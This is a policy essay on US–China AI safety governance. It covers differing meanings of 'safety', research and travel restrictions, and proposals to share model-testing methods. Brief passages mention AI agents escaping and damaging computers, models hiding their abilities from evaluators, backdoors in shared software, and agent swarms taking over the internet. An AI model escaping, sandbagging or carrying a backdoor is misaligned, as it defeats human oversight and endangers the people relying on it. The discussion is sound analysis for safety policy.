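| China (*anquan*) | Stability, evaluation, rights and interests | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same word but govern different things, a problem they call "structural incommensurability". The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb society. Officials can read each other's documents and agree on principles, but the word leads to different procedures in each place, and Guo and Zhang doubt that technical adjustments could align them.

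The American result rests on very little text. Each use of a word can fall inside at most 15 windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each turn up in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so each word seems to appear only once. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework discusses both qualities at length, so it was probably not in the sample. By the same arithmetic, "stability" appears about nine times in the Chinese texts. The European result is much better supported, since "health" appears 83 times.

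The choice of documents also affects the counts. The Chinese word for a label or identifier appears 58 times, as one would expect if the sample included China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. A sample built around TC260's safety frameworks would mention weapons and loss of control more often. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese score combines two ideas that Guo and Zhang counted separately in English.

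A study of this kind can show that a word has different associations in different texts, which would help negotiators decide what to define. It can't explain why the associations differ or what officials do with the rules, and Guo and Zhang acknowledge that practice may depart from the texts. Their claim about technical adjustments is more convincing for legal duties than for test methods. It is too strong for test methods because the Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software to test American and Chinese models.

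### One word, two duties

The United States and China both use the term "evaluation" but attach different duties to it. In the Chinese texts that Guo and Zhang studied, "evaluation" and "filing" often appear near *anquan*.

Suppose a company plans to offer the same chatbot in Shanghai and Chicago. Before launching in Shanghai, it has to assess the chatbot against TC260's list of 31 risks and give the results to the regulator. It has no such federal duty in Chicago, but it can sign a voluntary agreement with CAISI, whose evaluators concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

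Evaluators in Shanghai might pass a chatbot that writes excellent malware as long as it avoids forbidden political topics, while evaluators in Washington might worry about the malware and not the politics. So when Bessent said in November 2026 that the two countries expected to exchange practices for "evaluating" advanced models, each government could have had a different activity in mind.

The Commerce Department's statement also gives CAISI the job of assessing "adversary" AI systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence. A Chinese official who knows American evaluation mainly from CAISI's report on DeepSeek might reasonably see such evaluation as a way to judge a rival's products. That would make an offer to share evaluation methods sound less friendly than the Americans intended.

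### What changed in Washington in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Chinese drafters could still copy the text, but a foreign rule is less useful in a domestic argument once the foreign government has abandoned it. A Chinese official who wanted similar reporting could no longer point to an American requirement still in force.

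In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The federal technology news site FedScoop found the body's primary role "more or less the same". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

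Both descriptions fit parts of Lutnick's statement. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, but its international role changed. The old institute had helped found a network in which governments compared test methods. Lutnick told the new one to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Those instructions still let CAISI's staff learn from a foreign test, but would make it awkward for them to recommend a Chinese one.

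The White House's general plan for AI, *America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July. It calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and one of its headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The instruction under that heading, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, is to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

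In a committee such as SC 42, which writes international AI standards, this gives American delegates a reason to judge a proposal by who submitted it. It does less to stop American ideas from reaching China. If the Americans got more of their own methods into international standards, China might well adopt them, as it adopted the ISO standard on AI management.

Tech Policy Press also argues that the plan's drafters were more annoyed by burdensome regulation than by Chinese influence. If so, a strict proposal from Britain could meet the same resistance as a Chinese one. Just Security notes that China's own global plan, published that month, called for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and did not mention the United States. The two governments therefore disagreed about the purpose of international bodies as well as who should lead them.

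Some American politicians continued to use the word "safety". In November 2026, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders warned about "loss of control over advanced systems" (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

### American limits on research contact

Congress came close to restricting joint research in 2025, when the House passed the SAFE Research Act as part of the annual defence bill. According to the American Institute of Physics, the act would have made applicants for federal grants disclose five years of collaborations with researchers at Chinese institutions, gifts from people in China and trips there. It would also have denied grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. University groups and the American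 Physical Society opposed it, and, according to Harvard University's *Congress Wraps Up 2025* (2025), negotiators left it out of the final law.

A Senate bill of May 2026 would bar anyone with federal research funding from working with organisations on the government's restricted lists, including on joint papers, according to BillTrack50's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*. The ban would probably cover work with BAAI, the blacklisted Beijing academy that hosted the 2024 red-lines meeting. Congress Docket's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) reports that the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced.

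A rule can discourage people even if it never takes effect. On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference run by a foundation in California, announced that it would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, a large state-backed body, stopped funding members' trips to the conference. NeurIPS reversed the policy on March 27 and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. *Institutional Eligibility*, which sets out the corrected rule, applies it only to institutions on a much narrower Treasury list.

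According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), CAST kept to its own decision not to count papers at the 2026 NeurIPS conference when assessing scientists' work. This was a real loss of contact, because in 2025 Chinese researchers presented more papers at NeurIPS than Americans did, and Tsinghua University contributed more than any other institution.

Individual researchers have become cautious as well. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. An anonymous computer scientist at an American public university limits contact with Chinese colleagues even though all the research involved is public. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that Chinese–American partnership in AI research peaked in 2019, so some of the decline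 came well before the policies of 2025. Her figures cover AI research in general, so they can't show how much joint work on safety was lost.

### State ties on the Chinese side

CAST's decision shows how a state body can limit Chinese scientists without forbidding anything. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing for NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers. They feared that officials would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

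State ties also affect how Americans receive Chinese ideas. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were the two Chinese scientists on Bernie Sanders' panel in April 2026. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* pointed out that both had links to an expert committee backed by China's science ministry. Those links are real, and Xue's position makes him suspect in Washington even though it gives him influence in Beijing. The links also make both scientists worth talking to, because a Chinese expert with no official connections would have little chance of turning a foreign idea into policy.

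Chinese companies have the same problem. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on the risks of Chinese models, with one annex on state support for Chinese developers and another on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. That same month, employees of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, helped publish a framework for releasing open models safely. An American agency that found the framework useful would have to explain why it was taking advice from a company named in the second annex.

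### Travel, disclosure and development

Chinese limits on travel have tightened in stages. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities were concerned that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) noted that officials had issued warnings rather than a formal ban.

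By May 2026, selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than by rank. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state firms, but extending such limits to private companies was unusual. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that some of the selected people's spouses and children now needed approval too, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

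A regulation that took effect on September 15 adds a legal threat by letting authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). The CAC said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

None of these reports mentions safety research. But an engineer who explains how a company tests its strongest model may have to reveal what the model can do, and officials could treat that as confidential. The travel limits also apply to the people who know most about how companies test their models. A professor can describe a published method at a foreign workshop, but probably doesn't know why DeepSeek decided that an unreleased model was safe enough.

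Bloomberg describes the travel limits as part of China's effort to protect its technology and catch up with the United States. The same priority on development affects which foreign ideas China accepts. Officials relaxed the draft rules on generative AI within three months, and CnAISDA's founders left out the government testing that might have slowed Chinese developers. Guo and Zhang write that Chinese policy treats development and security as inseparable, so a safety idea has a better chance if its supporters can present it as good for industry. Washington's position is no longer very different. Its 2025 plan told officials that regulation must not stifle innovation, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

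### Contact that continued

These barriers reduced contact among researchers but did not end it. In 2025, Chinese and American scientists met in Singapore and signed a joint statement in Shanghai. The Brookings–Tsinghua group met in Munich in February 2026. The second International AI Safety Report, which had Chinese contributors, came out the same month.

Sanders held his panel on April 29. The Chinese scientists joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Xue Lan asked for "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate on safety despite their rivalry. Bessent was among those who criticised Sanders for including the Chinese scientists, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*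 (2026). Within weeks, Bessent was speaking for the administration about its own AI talks with China.

Contact also continued after the travel limits became known in May. Members of an American delegation attended CnAISDA's closed meeting in Shanghai in July, and Asia Society helped host talks in Beijing in August. Z.AI's open-model framework in November included feedback from Stephen Casper and cited his research on testing open models. In each case, the Chinese participants could stay in China. The limits may therefore have changed where people meet more than whether they meet, although organisers rarely announce meetings they had to cancel.

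### Which kind of failure?

Dolowitz and Marsh identify three types of failed transfer: uninformed, incomplete and inappropriate. These types cover only some of the cases in which an idea stalled or changed as it moved between the two countries.

| Case | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company commitments, December 2024 | Companies promised to test models but set no threshold for holding one back | Incomplete, if the drafters used the Seoul text |
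| CnAISDA | The founders adopted the idea of a national safety body without government testing | Incomplete |
| TC260's 2024 sentence on self-replication and weapons | TC260 put a vague duty among requirements meant to be verifiable, then dropped it | Inappropriate, if the idea was foreign |
| CAICT's early benchmark on hazardous chemicals | It looked for forbidden content and did not measure help with weapons | Uninformed, if CAICT was following American tests |
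| Zhipu's promise in Seoul | The company accepted the whole text but had published no policy by December 2025 | None |
| "Super intelligence" | Washington announced a shared term that Beijing did not use | None |
| Chinese scholars' draft AI laws | English translations were available, but no American rule is known to have drawn on them | None |
| The White House's definition of dangerous models | TC260 copied part of it, and Washington later revoked the original | None |

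The evidence is strongest for incomplete transfer, though "failure" may be the wrong word for it. CnAISDA gave the Chinese government a representative at international meetings, which was much of what it wanted. The companies that left thresholds out of their commitments may have done so knowingly.

Uninformed transfer is the hardest type to find. Chinese readers of American policy tend to be well informed, as Xin Yanyan's close study of California's chatbot law shows. The CAICT benchmark is only a possible case, because nobody has shown that it had an American source. And by late 2025 CAICT was measuring how much models help amateur hackers, so any misunderstanding did not last.

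The scheme describes borrowers who adopt a policy and get poor results, so it doesn't cover the remaining cases. Crossing a border probably doesn't explain why Zhipu failed to publish a policy, since five signatories from outside China had published nothing either.

The White House definition is the oddest case, because it transferred successfully to China and the policy then ended in the United States.

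## Should the two countries share more of their safety methods?

Many of the barriers between American and Chinese researchers are government policies, so governments could remove them. Few people in the debate want to remove every barrier or end all contact. Participants disagree about which methods the two countries can safely share, what each should ask for in return, and whether sharing would be enough.

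### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, while the two tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Governments and companies would still make the most important decisions at home, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not required.

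Sheehan expects sharing to make a disaster that crosses borders less likely, because systems in both countries would be safer, and to help each government learn more about the other's precautions. Without that knowledge, leaders tend to assume their rival is ignoring safety to move faster, which gives them a reason to do the same.

He suggests sharing a technique if it does much more for safety than for capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Suppose a Chinese AI agent has a 4% chance each year of escaping and damaging computers around the world. A technique that cut the risk by a quarter would lower it to 3%, and Americans would benefit too because some of those computers are theirs. In return, they would give up a 2% advantage over the Chinese model.

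Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether one worries more about an AI accident in China or about China taking the lead in AI. It is also hard to calculate because there is no single scale for safety, and Sheehan's figures are only illustrative. When a technique seems too risky to share, he suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

Others have made similar proposals. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, led by delegations of senior officials and technical experts. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) compares testing AI before release to crash-testing cars and recommends that American developers help the government decide what it can say without revealing secrets.

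### What a test can give away

The main technical objection is that safety knowledge and capability knowledge overlap. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful.

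Sharing testing methods can also help developers build more capable or more dangerous models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of it, a process called elicitation. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A Chinese laboratory that learned a better elicitation technique from American evaluators could use it to improve its own models. Even a scoring system could help someone who wanted to build a dangerous model, because it would show whether each new version was closer to that goal.

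Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of joint safety work for four risks. Such work could advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Kind of work | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn how a data centre is protected, or a rival builds in a way to cheat |
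| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments push for rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing test software or computers | Someone uses the shared computers to build a harmful system |
| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | A rival learns elicitation techniques or security secrets |

They concluded that verification and protocols were easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They based this judgement on reasoning and past examples, not experiments. The risks also vary within each area. For example, sharing general test software such as Britain's Inspect, or tests for biased or false answers, reveals little.

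The ranking poses a problem for Sheehan and Singer, because both prioritise tests for extreme dangers, which are among the hardest things to share. Singer suggests that the two sides could explain how they organise a red team without sharing the prompts they use to extract sensitive information or the specialist biology they feed into a model. Singer co-wrote the paper with Bucknall, so their views aren't independent.

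Much of the useful American material, such as the biology questions the Shanghai AI Laboratory used, is already public. Official talks would mainly add material that governments and companies keep private, which is more likely to be sensitive.

The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A shutdown procedure for AI agents might be similarly safe to explain, but a technique for drawing out a model's full hacking ability is not, because it would also help a hacker.

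China Media Project argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A better way to make chatbots refuse questions about pathogens could also be used to make them refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. But Chinese companies already have to make their chatbots refuse forbidden questions, so an American method might not add much to their ability to censor.

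### Whether to bargain over chips

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, supports talks but expects them to achieve little on their own. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing uses safety dialogues to seek the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans brought technical experts and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. A magazine article, *MAD problem*, cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. But the Chinese delegation also included officials who work on AI rules.

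McGuire wants to limit talks to safety while keeping "maximum pressure" on chips. He puts China eight months behind the United States and thinks tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. If China then feared American AI, he argues, it would have a reason to accept an agreement that also put modest limits on the United States, and it would be more likely to comply because it would fear detection and retaliation.

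China's nuclear policy is evidence against this prediction. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. It might respond the same way to a growing AI gap. The United States might also see less need to limit itself if it had a two-year lead.

Other analysts disagree about whether to loosen or tighten chip export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider trading looser controls for a safety pact, since the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo thinks publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on safety grounds, because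 companies in both countries would feel more pressure to rush out products if Chinese models caught up.

Sheehan would not trade chips for safety because he doubts that anyone would do safety work well as a reluctant concession to another country. Making AI safe takes years of work on a problem that keeps changing. Even a government that promises to run a test can't easily promise that its engineers will look hard for failures. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

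Someone can reject this trade and still oppose the controls. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) calls them a policy of the past that pushes China towards self-sufficiency, yet MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of the safety talks. Chips may also be worth less in a bargain than either side assumes. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own.

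### Chinese conditions and suspicions

Several Chinese experts want exchanges like those Sheehan describes. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their views from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to trade methods for testing models and reporting incidents. She insisted that the exchange be mutual and said China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

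Cai also opposed a "closed club" of technological powers and wanted developing countries to have a say. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective governance. These positions are compatible if the two countries start the work and others join later, but if Americans and Chinese design a test in private first, it could look to everyone else like a rule imposed on them.

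The main Chinese suspicion is that safety is a pretext for holding China back. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. The account later published a detailed agenda for the same talks, so it was suspicious of them but did not reject them.

American statements have given the suspicion some support. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei may sincerely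 believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but a Chinese official could reasonably notice that the plan would slow China more than the United States.

Former American officials such as Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argue that talks let Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. This argument is a good way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also confirms the fear, which *MAD problem* attributes to some people in China, that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain the country's secrets.

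In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao asks Washington not to see every part of AI governance as technological containment. Fu's *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* makes the same appeal in its title. Separating safety from containment would be easier if both governments treated model testing as a technical subject, but CAISI's instructions include looking for threats in adversaries' AI.

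### Confidence without trust

Twelve days before Bessent's September meeting with He Lifeng, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. China called the accusation groundless. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that analysts disagreed about how much could be done in such conditions. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said substantive progress would come only after the two sides built trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought an alert system only required both sides to acknowledge that they were vulnerable.

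Sheehan distinguishes trust in the other side's intentions from confidence that it understands the risks. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can't simply believe them, but they can ask how China tests for it. The answer often shows whether anyone has thought about the problem. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action. China could still send well-informed experts whom its companies ignore.

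The two countries need less trust to share safety methods than to rely on each other's promises of restraint. Suppose CAISI describes a way to catch models that hide their abilities. The Shanghai laboratory could train a model to hide an ability and test whether the method works, without trusting CAISI. If China instead promised that no company would release a model above some threshold, American officials would need access to unreleased models to check. McGuire calls any agreement with China "impossible to verify", which is a strong objection to promises of restraint but a much weaker one to sharing methods.

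Earlier promises support his caution. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support hacking that steals trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Political crises can also stop an exchange that was going well. China suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

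It is harder to establish whether exchanges change behavior. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six participants in unofficial talks or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

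The survey was tiny, and Kimmel drew most of the respondents from his own contacts. The former officials may understand better how talks fail, or they may be judging AI by disputes over trade and Taiwan. The two groups' combined ratings favoured weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity and non-state actors, where neither government gains from the other's failure. One ChinaFile contributor sees a small but real chance of an early agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers could also count how many companies began screening under such a rule.

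By Chu's argument, the talks are useful to Washington if American officials learn which risks Chinese developers have overlooked, even if the developers do nothing about those risks.

### Proposals for binding limits

Some people think sharing methods would not reduce the pressure to release models first. Suppose an American and a Chinese company both know how to find a dangerous flaw in their models, but fixing it would take six months. Each might fix the flaw if the other also waited, but release its model immediately if it expected the other to release first. An enforceable agreement could solve that problem, but a better test would not.

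Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, and predicted that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months if researchers did not slow down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to begin "pacing the frontier" at their September meeting to create time for safety work. In Plan A, a scenario Kimmel describes, the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029.

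Supporters of an agreement can point to Chinese statements of concern. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, lists several, including TC260's warning that self-improving AI might develop faster than humans can control. These statements show that Chinese institutions recognise the danger, but not that Beijing would accept limits. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals like Plan A as a covert way to contain China.

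The United States isn't offering limits either. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down when they met in September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators made no substantive progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China has never had such a crisis with the United States, and McGuire considers it irresponsible to wait for one. He also doubted that the two countries would give up the advantages of AI in any military area except nuclear weapons. The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November would be evidence against that prediction if China confirmed it.

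Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. They could prepare for that now by working on verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues judged easier for rivals to share. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty shows how a government can limit what inspectors learn. Members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country being photographed could inspect the plane first. An equivalent for AI might reveal how much computing power a company had used without revealing what it had trained. Methods for doing this are still at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering by the people whose computers they monitored.
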